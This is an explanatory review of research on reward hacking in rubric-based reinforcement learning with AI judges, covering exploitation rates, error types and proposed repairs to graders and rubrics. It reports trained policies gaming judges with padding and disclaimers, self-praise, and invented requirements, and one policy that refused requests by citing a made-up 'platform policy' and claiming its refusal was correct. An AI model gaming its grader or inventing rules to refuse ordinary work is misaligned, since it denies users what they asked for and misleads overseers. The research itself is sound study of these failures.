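The burn rubric has three positive criteria: cool water (weight 5), jewellery (3) and an explanation of emergency care (2). At one checkpoint, the training judge credits only the cool water. At the next, it also credits the jewellery, correctly, and the explanation of emergency care, because of the empty sentence about hospitals. All three reference judges reject that last credit. The new credits have a total weight of 5, and the rejected one accounts for 2 of that, so the exploitation rate is 40%. The water doesn't count because its credit isn't new. If even one reference judge had accepted the hospital sentence, the rate would have been zero, which is why Mahmoud and colleagues treat their figures as lower bounds.

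The rate covers 300 test questions per subject. Under the weak judge, it rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Two larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, also started near 39% under the weak judge in medicine and rose by about 25 percentage points, so the problem isn't limited to very small models.

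The rate is a share, so it could rise because the policy runs out of genuine improvements to make, even if the policy isn't getting worse. Running out of improvements would still be a reason to stop training, but the scores help to distinguish it from a decline. The table shows the medical policies' scores from the reference judges and on HealthBench, where physicians wrote the rubrics and GPT-4.1 did the grading.

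| Training step | Reference judges, weak-judge policy | HealthBench, weak-judge policy | HealthBench, strong-judge policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.246 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.332 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.365 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 300 | 0.369 | 0.282 | 0.317 |
| 450 | 0.360 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

Even training against the weak judge improved the policy at first, raising both outside scores a good deal in the first 200 steps. The HealthBench score then lost about a fifth of its gain. (The paper reports a 25% loss, but its own figures give 19%.) The weak judge's scores kept rising throughout, so a developer who watched only those would have had no reason to stop training.

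Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compared the probabilities it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The closer the two probabilities, the more the policy writes as if it had seen the rubric. Within each run, this measure correlated with the reference judges' scores at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of when those scores peaked.

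In the same experiment, the untrained medical model scored 0.75 with the reference judges when the rubric was in its prompt. Without the rubric, training under the weak judge never raised its score above 0.38. The model could evidently already write most of what the rubrics required, and much of what it had to learn was to predict those requirements.

### Three ways to earn undeserved credit

The four runs produced 53,447 cases in which the training judge credited a criterion and all three reference judges rejected it. Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe each mistake in one sentence and then grouped the descriptions into three kinds, shown here with invented examples from the burn rubric.

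| Error | Share of cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | The answer says to take off jewellery but not to leave anything stuck to the burn |
| Inferring content that the answer doesn't state | 34.6% | The answer says to "watch the burn carefully", and the judge takes this to cover emergency care |
| Accepting a related topic as a match | 29.4% | The answer recommends a cold compress, and the judge credits cool running water |

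The first kind is surprising because the judges were instructed to mark a criterion as met only if the answer satisfied every part of it.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues infer that the errors come from limits of rubric grading in general, not from the weaknesses of one model. They may be right, but one model described every mistake and a smaller model from the same family sorted the descriptions, so some of the similarity could come from how these models describe mistakes.

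### When better grading doesn't help

These errors are faults in the grading, and a stronger judge made far fewer of them. Mahmoud and colleagues then asked whether the policy trained with that judge actually gave better answers.

The three reference judges compared the trained policy's answers with the original model's on 500 medical questions. With the rubric, the judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of the questions. Without it, the same three models preferred the original on 78.4%. Both methods produced a clear winner by majority vote on 432 questions. On 304 of these, the judges favoured the trained policy with the rubric and the original without it, while the reverse happened on only 8.

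In the rubric-free comparison, the judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Original model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

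The overall rating fell less under the strong judge than under the weak one. In medicine it fell by 0.95 points rather than 2.26, and in science by 0.31 rather than 1.65. But even in the best of the four runs, science with the strong judge, the trained policy won only 37.6% of rubric-free comparisons with the model it started from.

The most likely cause is that the rubrics mostly reward adding things. Mahmoud and colleagues used a model to classify 12,956 criteria and found that presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. A rubric's author can list the facts a good answer should contain, but can hardly list every way it might mislead or ramble.

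During training, the share of presence-based weight that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its performance on the other criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was on safety disclaimers such as advice to consult a doctor, which a policy can add to almost any medical answer regardless of the question. The policy improved much less, from 21.1% to 33.7%, on criteria that required a specific claim, which made up nearly half of the weight.

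The answers also grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. To see whether length and rubric credit rose together, Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same question at different points in training. Comparing across questions would have hidden the pattern, because hard questions have both low scores and many errors. Within questions, credit on presence-based criteria correlated 0.53 with length, 0.44 with the number of factual claims and 0.20 with the number of false ones. Credit on the other criteria did not correlate with length.

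Presence-based credit did not correlate with the *share* of claims that were false (−0.01), so the policy seems to have made more false claims mainly because it made more claims. This matters for interpreting the fall in factual correctness, because the judges were instructed to rate it by the number of errors. An answer with five or more false claims got the lowest rating, however many true claims it also made. The figures therefore don't show that the policy became less reliable sentence by sentence. The count may well matter to someone reading advice about a burn, though, since one false instruction can do harm.

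The comparison "without the rubric" also used criteria. The judges' instructions listed the five qualities in the table, and the judges had to pay special attention to factual correctness and prefer a short accurate answer to a longer one with several mistakes. These instructions are better described as a general rubric with strong penalties for error and padding. A judge with different instructions might have rated the trained policy more favorably, and Mahmoud and colleagues didn't ask people which answers they preferred overall.

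Still, the criteria in those instructions are reasonable, and a drop of nearly three points in conciseness is hard to dismiss. The disagreement can't be resolved with HealthBench, although the weak judge's failure did show up there. The strong-judge policy scored well above the original on HealthBench, but 76% of the weight in the benchmark's rubrics is also presence-based, so it may have the same gap as the training rubrics.

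### How far the evidence goes

Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that the link between presence-based rubrics and worse answers is a correlation. They didn't train a policy on more balanced rubrics to see whether the decline would disappear. They also ran each setting only once, with one random seed, so it is unclear how much a second run would differ.

The reference judges are another weak point. Mahmoud and colleagues checked them against about 3,200 expert marks each in medicine and science. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which weights passes and failures equally and has a maximum of 100.

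| Judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak training judge) | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong training judge) | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.7 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.9 | 81.3 |

These figures are within the range of agreement between human experts on similar rubrics, and they confirm that GPT-4o-mini was the worst judge. But they don't show that the reference judges were better than GPT-OSS-120B, which matched them. When all three reference judges rejected a credit that GPT-OSS-120B had given, they may usually have been right, since three judges are less likely to all make the same mistake than one judge is to make it alone. The human check doesn't establish that they were, so the strong judge's exploitation rate of 15% to 21% is less certain than the weak judge's steep rise.

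### Adding a bias on purpose

A real judge has many biases at once, and nobody knows the true quality of the answers. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with both difficulties by adding a bias of their own. In their system, CHERRL, one judge scores an answer against the rubric, and a second judge looks only for a chosen feature, such as self-praise. The policy receives

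training score = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

The rubric score runs from 0 to 1, so the bonus is worth half the scale. Wang and colleagues call the rubric score "clean", meaning only that nobody added a bias to it. The judge that produces it, Qwen3.5-27B, may still have biases of its own. Two of the researchers graded a sample of answers by hand, and their scores differed from the judge's by an average of 0.095.

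In one experiment, researchers trained the small model Qwen3-4B to follow instructions and to answer HealthBench's medical questions. For each task, they tested four grader biases, which rewarded particular words, a warm closing, self-praise and a fixed format. In six of the eight settings, the model learned to exploit the bias, and its training score rose while its score without the bias stalled or fell.

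No hacking appeared with the warm closing in instruction-following or the fixed format in medicine. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because the policy almost never produced these features in those tasks. That is plausible because GRPO can reward a feature only after it appears in at least one answer in a group. A serious bias in the judge can therefore do no harm for hundreds of steps, though the policy might still have discovered it in a longer run.

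Where hacking appeared, it began between step 68 and step 478. Wang and colleagues think the policy finds a shortcut sooner when the shortcut tends to accompany success at the real task. They measured this association with an odds ratio over the first 60 steps, before any hacking began. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. Suppose 20 of 100 successful answers contain self-praise, which gives odds of 20/80 = 0.25, and 32 of 100 unsuccessful answers do, which gives odds of 32/68 = 0.47. The odds ratio is 0.25/0.47 = 0.53, which is below 1 because self-praise is more common in the unsuccessful answers. A ratio above 1 means the shortcut is more common in successful answers.

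| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Step when hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Warm closing | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medicine | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Medicine | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

When good answers happen to contain a shortcut, training that rewards good answers also makes the shortcut more common, which gives the policy more chances to collect the bonus for using it. If the shortcut appears mostly in bad answers, their low rubric scores discourage the policy from using it.

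The data support the idea less firmly than the table suggests. There are only six runs, and the two latest are both self-praise, which might be slow to spread for another reason, such as being rare at the start. Wang and colleagues also repeated two of the settings with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0 and report that the relationship held, but their figures show the opposite. With both bonuses, the format in instruction-following had a higher odds ratio than the particular words in medicine, yet the policy took much longer to find it (316 steps against 133 with the smaller bonus, and 262 against 70 with the larger). The two settings involve different tasks, so this doesn't refute the idea, but it suggests that the odds ratio is only one of several influences.

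How easily the policy can produce the feature also matters. When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B for each feature, it produced the words, the warm closing and the self-praise at least 95% of the time, but the format only 66% of the time. In medicine, the share of answers with the rewarded words rose from 20% to 60% in about 20 steps. The share with the format took 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, and doubling the bonus didn't speed it up.

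CHERRL's best contribution is a control group. Wang and colleagues also trained the policy without any bonus, which raised its HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. Training with the bonus for self-praise lowered the score to 36.1. Training with the bonuses for the words and the warm closing left the score slightly above the original model's, but 3 to 4 points below the control's. Since only the bonus differed, this is much better evidence of cause than Mahmoud and colleagues could offer, although it concerns a single large bias, added deliberately.

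Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent that reads training logs and estimates when hacking began, without access to the clean scores. The better version's estimates were off by an average of 20 steps across the six runs. All six runs contained hacking, so the test doesn't measure how often the agent raises false alarms.

### Excellent scores for refusing to answer

Mahmoud and colleagues found that a stronger judge is harder to exploit. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge that reasons before scoring is even harder to exploit. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a larger model's scores as a stand-in for the truth. Their reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, the same model Mahmoud and colleagues used as their strong training judge. It scored about 164,000 answers on a scale from 0 to 9, and Liu and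 colleagues trained smaller judges on these scores. Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately. Others reasoned first, and most of these had learned by imitating the reference judge's written reasoning.

The small judges agreed closely with the reference judge on fixed answers, but policies trained with them turned out very differently.

| Training judge | Agreement on fixed answers | Policy's score from the reference judge |
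|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.88 | Rose, then collapsed |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 0.90 | Rose, then collapsed |
| 4B, reasoning learned without imitation | 0.85 | Stayed low or fell |
| 4B, reasoning learned by imitation | 0.86 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning learned by imitation | 0.89 | Rose to a high level |

A developer choosing a judge by agreement would have picked the 14B judge with rubrics, which scored slightly higher than the 8B reasoning judge but led to severe reward hacking. The rubrics, which the reference judge had written separately for each question, raised agreement a little but did not prevent the hacking. Liu and colleagues also tried penalizing drift from the original model at four different strengths, and none of them prevented it.

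The policies trained with the imitating judges look successful from their scores alone, which climbed slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply. Liu and colleagues read the answers of one of these policies, based on Llama 3.1 8B, to find out what it had learned.

The trained model had learned to refuse requests. When one user asked for at least 350 words on which habits a person should change to become successful, it replied that "platform policy" prevented it from writing any text. It then added a line marking the end of its response, a note saying that the response had correctly refused the task, and a made-up policy that forbade 350-word texts and advice about habits. The reference judge treated the made-up policy as real and the refusal as therefore correct, and gave the answer 9 out of 9. Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 answers, and all of them used this strategy.

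The reference judge had instructions to look for answers designed to win a high score and rate them very poor. Liu and colleagues rewrote the instructions several times to target this trick, but it still worked.

It also worked on a judge that had played no part in the training. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares each model's answers with a baseline's, this small policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's harder technical questions. Another policy, trained with a judge that compared two answers at a time, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the technical questions. It had learned to add false requirements to the user's request that its own answer met and the competing answer didn't.

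### Checking one AI judge with another

Mahmoud and colleagues detected hacking from the gap between the training judge and the reference judges. Liu and colleagues' refusals produced hardly any gap, because both judges gave them high scores. A simple model shows why:

training judge's score = quality + shared error + its own error

reference judge's score = quality + shared error + its own error

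Subtracting one judge's score from the other's cancels out both the answer's quality and any error the judges share. Suppose the policy's answers lose 2 points of quality but gain 3 points from an error that both judges make. Both scores rise by 1 and the gap between them doesn't change, so the policy appears to have improved.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) argues that an imperfect reference judge is acceptable because a fixed bias can neither create nor remove a widening gap. That holds for a bias such as general harshness. But the reference judge's tendency to favor made-up policies had no effect on scores until the model being trained started inventing them, and then it affected nearly every answer.

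Two judges are especially likely to share errors when one was trained on the other's output. Liu and colleagues trained their small judges to imitate the reference judge's reasoning, and without this step the policies didn't get high scores from the reference judge. The training may have passed on the reference judge's tendency to accept claims too readily, along with its standards. GPT-4.1 wasn't used to train the small judges, but it isn't a fully independent check either, because it and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI. Liu and colleagues didn't report whether a judge from another developer would have accepted the refusals.

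Mahmoud and colleagues sensibly guard against this by using models from three developers and asking the question in two ways. The rubric-free comparison revealed a decline that the same judges had missed when they used the rubric. But neither method would reveal a weakness that all three models have both with and without the rubric. The runs under the strong judge also lasted fewer than 500 steps, while the refusals increased sharply only after 700 or more. The studies' steps aren't directly comparable, but the strong judge might have failed in a longer run.

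People would have spotted the refusals at once, since the user asked for an essay and didn't get one. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their reference judges with human experts, but only on answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which had never been trained against those rubrics. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well the reference judges grade answers from a policy trained against a judge for hundreds of steps.

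## Do repairs to the grader or the rubric work?

A judge can grade fixed answers well and still ruin a policy trained against it, as Liu and colleagues' 14B judge did. A stronger judge helped in Mahmoud and colleagues' study, but the policy's answers still looked worse when judged without the rubric. The right test of a repair is therefore to train one policy with it and another without it, then compare their answers by a standard not used in training. Several repairs pass some version of this test, but most of the gains are small, and sometimes a simpler method works as well.

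### Penalising one feature

The simplest repair takes points away for the unwanted feature. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, did this for length, using

reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens ÷ 100)

They trained the small model Llama 3.2 3B against one of the newer Skywork reward models. They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and did four runs at each setting. When λ is 8, cutting 50 tokens from an answer raises its score by 4 points.

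| | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model states in its answers | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only exam accuracy and length would have called the penalty a success. Training without the penalty didn't change confidence or trivia accuracy, which shows that the penalty caused the damage.

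Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. The policy can no longer raise its reward by writing more, so it exploits another feature that the reward model scores highly. Fein and colleagues found that reward models already give lower scores to hedges such as "I'm not entirely sure". Hedges also use up tokens, so the length penalty further increases the reward for dropping them. This explanation is plausible, but stated confidence rose by only 0.04 while accuracy fell by 15 points, so the policy may also have cut reasoning that helped it find the answer.

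### Why a fixed test set can't settle it

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed sample of answers can tell a removed bias from a relocated one. The reason is visible in the policy that training aims for when it includes a penalty for drift:

probability of an answer after training ∝ probability before training × exp(reward ÷ β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β is again the strength of the drift penalty. A fixed sample can show the rewards, but not how often a particular policy would write each answer.

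Suppose a reward model gives a careful, correct answer one point for its length and a short, wrong answer one point for its confidence, so the two tie. Removing the length bonus puts the wrong answer one point ahead. If β is 1, the odds of the wrong answer rise by a factor of about 2.7. A policy that used to write the wrong answer 1% of the time now writes it about 3% of the time, which hardly matters, but one that used to write it 30% of the time now writes it 54% of the time. Any test of the reward model on fixed answers gives the same result for both policies.

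The theorem holds even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer in the sample. For the same sample and reward model, the same correction can succeed, succeed but introduce a new bias, move the bias elsewhere or overcorrect, depending only on the starting policy.

| Quality of the policy's answers | Other surface features stay the same | Another surface feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Improves | Bias removed | Improvement with a new bias |
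| Stays the same | No effect | Bias relocated |
| Gets worse | Overcorrection | Bias relocated |

To find the right cell, a developer has to compare answers from policies trained with and without the correction, measuring both their quality and several surface features. Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring at least length, confidence and agreement with the user. This comparison can only rule out problems with the features the developer measures.

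Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published repairs, and none came with the evidence needed to show that it worked. For 12, researchers had shown better answers after training but hadn't checked whether other features changed. For another 13, nobody had measured the quality of the trained policy's answers. For the remaining five, quality fell in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of these comes from Lamparth and colleagues' own re-tests. The missing evidence doesn't mean that the other 25 repairs failed, and Lamparth and colleagues had only just proposed the standard of evidence used here.

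One of the re-tested methods estimates how reward varies with length and subtracts the estimate. On one set of questions, it cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. However, when answers to the same question were compared, as they are when a developer uses the scores to choose an answer, four of the five reward models now scored shorter answers higher. Fein and colleagues' method of removing a linear direction did better, and the selected answers still improved for four of the five reward models.

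### Dropping criteria at random

A rubric may have dozens of criteria, and a policy can learn a trick for each one that the judge grades loosely. *Rubric Dropout* tries to make such tricks less dependable. At each training step, the policy writes 16 answers to a question, and the training program picks a new random share of that question's criteria to ignore, always keeping at least three. It scores all 16 answers on the remaining criteria, and GRPO compares the scores and updates the policy. The answers have to share one selection, because otherwise an answer could score higher just by drawing easier criteria. The method adds almost no computation, since the judge marks every criterion in a single request anyway.

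Four of the 16 burn answers added the empty sentence about hospitals. If the program ignores the criterion on emergency care, all 16 get the same score and the sentence gives no advantage. But a proper explanation of emergency care would give no advantage either, so it isn't obvious why the method should discourage tricks more than real improvements.

*Rubric Dropout* concedes that, on average, dropping criteria only shrinks the differences between answers, which GRPO then rescales. But dropping criteria changes the noise, so an answer that leads because of one criterion wins at some steps and not at others, while an answer that leads on many criteria wins fairly steadily. The paper offers this only as an intuition. The noise would also affect an answer that leads because of a real improvement on one criterion.

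The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded the model's answers to new questions with different rubrics. In the medical run without dropout, the reference score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score rose to 72%. In science, the reference score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600.

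| Reference score | Medicine, peak | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% of criteria dropped | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% of criteria dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropping about half the criteria raised the late scores by about 2 points in medicine and 7 in science, but it hardly changed the peaks. In science the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak. Stopping the ordinary science run at its best checkpoint would give a model that scored 67.5%, ten points above the late average with dropout. The method therefore seems to limit the damage from training for too long. That is useful because finding the best checkpoint takes a good reference judge, and the one used here cost 20 times as much as the training judge.

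The gain in medicine may also be smaller than it looks. Almost every setting had only one run, but the 4-billion-parameter model in medicine had two with half the criteria dropped. The first averaged 26.2% late in training, 3 points above the run without dropout. The second averaged 23.1%, which is no gain. The larger gains in science are harder to attribute to chance.

Many rubrics contain near-duplicate criteria, so a trick may still earn points when the program ignores one copy. If the program ignores each criterion with probability 0.5, it removes both copies only a quarter of the time. Block Dropout sorts similar criteria into blocks beforehand and keeps or drops each block as a whole. It raised late scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points, but the 2.8 comes from a comparison with the weaker of the two runs just described. Both Block Dropout runs did slightly worse than the stronger one.

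Putting more weight on the criteria that best separate the policy's current answers did not help. The late medical score was 27.0%, lower than in the run with no repair. This may be because the policy's answers differ most on the criteria it is learning to game.

### Criteria that stand or fall together

Mahmoud and colleagues suspected that rubrics fail because they mostly reward adding things, which suggests writing more negative criteria. But in a weighted sum, an answer can offset the penalty from a negative criterion with points from other criteria. Under HealthBench's rule, an answer that recommends butter loses 4 points, but it can earn 5 by mentioning jewellery and emergency care. The rubric's author also has to foresee each fault to write a criterion for it.

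*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) changes how the criteria add up to a score. Its method, ProRubric, uses a language model to sort a question's criteria into two to five groups before training. An answer earns a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. Each group also has a failure clause, a condition such as delaying urgent care that cancels the group's credit. In the burn rubric, the criteria on water, jewellery and butter could form one group worth 12 of the 14 points. The answer that scored 8/14 despite recommending butter would then score zero.

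The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions, with three runs per method, and measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's criteria for each question, the kind of score that training is meant to raise. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on, such as stating an emergency referral clearly. The judge that graded both came from a different developer than the judge used in training.

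| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with answers 42% shorter | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum, with different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.9 | 34.5 |
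| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Ordinary training raised coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half. Shortening the answers barely helped, and a penalty for drift restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to stop the policy from learning. Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the loss, which is good evidence that summing the criteria causes some of the loss.

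In a test on the untrained model's answers, naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the weighted-sum reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A policy could therefore increase its reward by replacing that advice with the name of an item. When the criteria were grouped, naming an item earned nothing.

ProRubric does not fix most of the damage. Credit adds up across groups, so extra material still raises the score, and the policy's answers grew from 3,000 characters before training to about 9,800 after. The failure clauses raised appropriateness by 2.3 points, which is within the variation between runs. Asking the judge for one overall score worked as well as ProRubric and is simpler. Gunjal and colleagues also got their strongest model by using one overall score.

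For medical advice, a method that doesn't use the rubric as a reward beat every repair to the reward in this study. Training the model to imitate sample answers released with the same rubric collection gave an appropriateness of 66.3, well above even the untrained model, and a HealthBench score about the same as ProRubric's. But imitation made the model worse in other areas, including a loss of 5.7 points on a medical exam.

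### Finding a rubric's faults before training

Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, provide a list of faults to look for. Their taxonomy, RIFT, has nine:

- subjective language
- criteria that a grader has no evidence to check
- several requirements in one criterion
- missing criteria
- criteria that don't fit the task
- criteria too rigid to accept other good answers
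- redundant criteria
- criteria that are easy to game
- weights that don't match importance

They borrow explicitly from Messick, treating missing content as construct underrepresentation and irrelevant requirements as a source of construct-irrelevant variance.

To see whether a program could detect these faults, Aich and colleagues took 60 rubrics by human experts and planted one of the first eight faults at a time, making 720 faulty versions. They then computed 17 measures of each rubric. One of these, the content validity ratio, asks a panel whether a criterion is essential:

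ratio = (votes for "essential" − half the panel) ÷ half the panel

Four votes out of five give (4 − 2.5) ÷ 2.5 = 0.6. A simple classifier using the 17 measures identified the planted fault 75.0% of the time, compared with 56.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. The comparison favours the classifier because it used the change between each faulty rubric and its clean original, while Claude was given only one version of each rubric. A developer with a new rubric would also have no clean original to compare it with.

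Aich and colleagues also report that 10 of 48 expert rubrics gave more weight to less essential criteria. The expert panel consisted of five personas played by GPT-5.5, so this finding is a disagreement between a language model and the rubrics' human authors, who may have been right. The study didn't train any policy on the corrected rubrics. That test may be worth running, because RIFT counts combining several requirements as a fault, yet ProRubric combined them on purpose and got better answers.

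*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a rubric by attacking it. One language model writes an answer meant to meet every criterion while failing the task. If the grader gives the answer full marks, a second model checks, without access to the rubric, whether the answer's fault is real and serious. A third model then rewrites the criteria to catch that fault, and a reviewer checks that the rewrite keeps the other valid criteria. In one example, a rubric requires only that the answer name the capital of France, so an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks. The same attack could have shown that the burn rubric lacked a criterion on blisters.

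The process runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three rounds without an accepted change. Grading with the finished rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, averaged over nine test sets, compared with 70.1% for the original rubrics and 74.0% for the best rival method. The finished rubrics had only slightly more criteria than the originals. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible faults without writing out a bad answer.

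Yang and colleagues then trained three small models on general questions from chatbot users, and their repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. HealthBench-Hard is a more independent check because its physician-written criteria played no part in the training. On it, Qwen3-4B scored 35.3 before training, 36.0 after training on the original rubrics and 37.9 with the repaired ones, while the best rival method reached 37.2. The improvement is modest, and Yang and colleagues call their evidence about reward hacking indirect. They report no reference scores over the course of training, so a later decline could have gone unnoticed. The same model was also used as attacker, quality judge and repairer, so the process would miss any fault that this model doesn't classify as one.

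### Telling excellent answers from good ones

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that scoring errors among the best answers do the most harm. This follows from the formula for the trained policy. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β at 0.1, training boosts an answer that scores 1 about 148 times as much as one that scores 0.5. Giving the top score to a flawed answer can therefore spoil the policy, even though misranking two bad answers makes little difference.

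The method starts with a rubric written by GPT-4.1 and 16 answers per question from strong models. GPT-4.1 compares the two answers that score highest under the current rubric and adds or changes criteria to separate them. The process then repeats with the new rubric. In one medical example, two answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion about the need for urgent imaging.

The policy trained with the original rubrics beat a strong comparison model on 21.7% of health questions, and the one trained with the refined rubrics won on 34.4%. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the answers. This was deliberate, to keep differences in preference between models out of the experiment, but it makes the win rate a poor independent check. HealthBench is a better check, and the score on it rose from 0.300 to 0.351. In longer runs, scores still fell eventually, but later than with the original rubrics.

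The new criterion about imaging is also presence-based, and only 6.6% of the refinements that Zhang and colleagues classified introduced penalties or prohibitions. Their method may therefore make a rubric better at distinguishing between responses without correcting its bias towards adding things. Results on HealthBench can't rule this out, because its rubrics have the same bias.

### Revising the rubric during training

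People who write a rubric before training can't anticipate every way a policy might exploit it. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) keeps adding criteria during training by comparing answers from the current policy with answers from a reference policy. It reports gains of up to 8% over fixed rubrics on several benchmarks. One of these, GPQA, contains difficult science questions with known answers, so a policy can't raise its score there with wrong answers that appeal to a judge. The method requires comparisons throughout training, and the new criteria can address only faults that already appear in the policy's answers.

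In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) revise the rubric and the grading together. They began with 1,000 answers that had each earned credit for some criterion, and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met the criterion from each answer. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic statements, they gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, respectively. Deleting the relevant content reduced credit more than deleting generic statements, but both judges still credited most of the answers that no longer met the criterion.

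In their remedy, the judge gives three scores for each criterion, based on whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is there, and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest score is used. A small separate model tries to answer factual questions using only the policy's answer, and the policy gets a higher reward when that model succeeds. After each stage of training, the program shifts weight towards the kinds of criteria the policy keeps failing and clarifies loose wording. For instance, "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location". The program keeps a new wording only if it makes the grades agree better with a panel of reference judges.

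PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions with answers by experts, provides an independent check.

| Training method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-e2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with a fixed rubric | 72.4% | 70.0% | 51.6% |
| Best alternative training algorithm | 76.6% | 76.6% | 70.8% |
| MetaRubric | 78.4% | 76.8% | 72.0% |

Most of MetaRubric's gains over GRPO, which range from 6 to 20.4 points, come from changing the training algorithm. MetaRubric beat the best alternative by 0.2 to 1.8 points, and each setting was run only once. On HealthBench-Hard, it beat GRPO by 2.5 to 3.2 points, but another algorithm did slightly better than MetaRubric for Qwen3-4B. MetaRubric also requires extra judging, a reader model, a panel of reference judges and a second version of every training question with one fact changed.

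Fan and Yoon also retrained Qwen3-4B from the start on the final rubric, without revising it further. It scored 9.0 on HealthBench-Hard, compared with 8.8 for the untrained model, 10.6 for ordinary GRPO with a fixed rubric, and 13.0 for the full method. If more runs confirm this result, developers can't develop a rubric this way once and then reuse it, because its value depends on matching the mistakes a particular policy is making at the time.

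## Where does the comparison with essay scoring hold, and where does it fail?

Fan and Yoon's finished rubric helped little when they used it to retrain the same model from the start, and Pearson's template detector caught fewer examinees each time the examinees switched templates. In both cases, a fixed grader did not keep up with changes in the writing it graded. This comparison is an inference, though, and the two failures may have different causes.

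### Building, checking and using a grader

The comparison holds best for how people build and check graders. Page fitted his formula to teachers' judgments, and developers fit reward models to people's choices between answers. Both then check the grader on answers whose writers weren't trying to satisfy it. Once the grader is in use, students want better marks, or an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more common.

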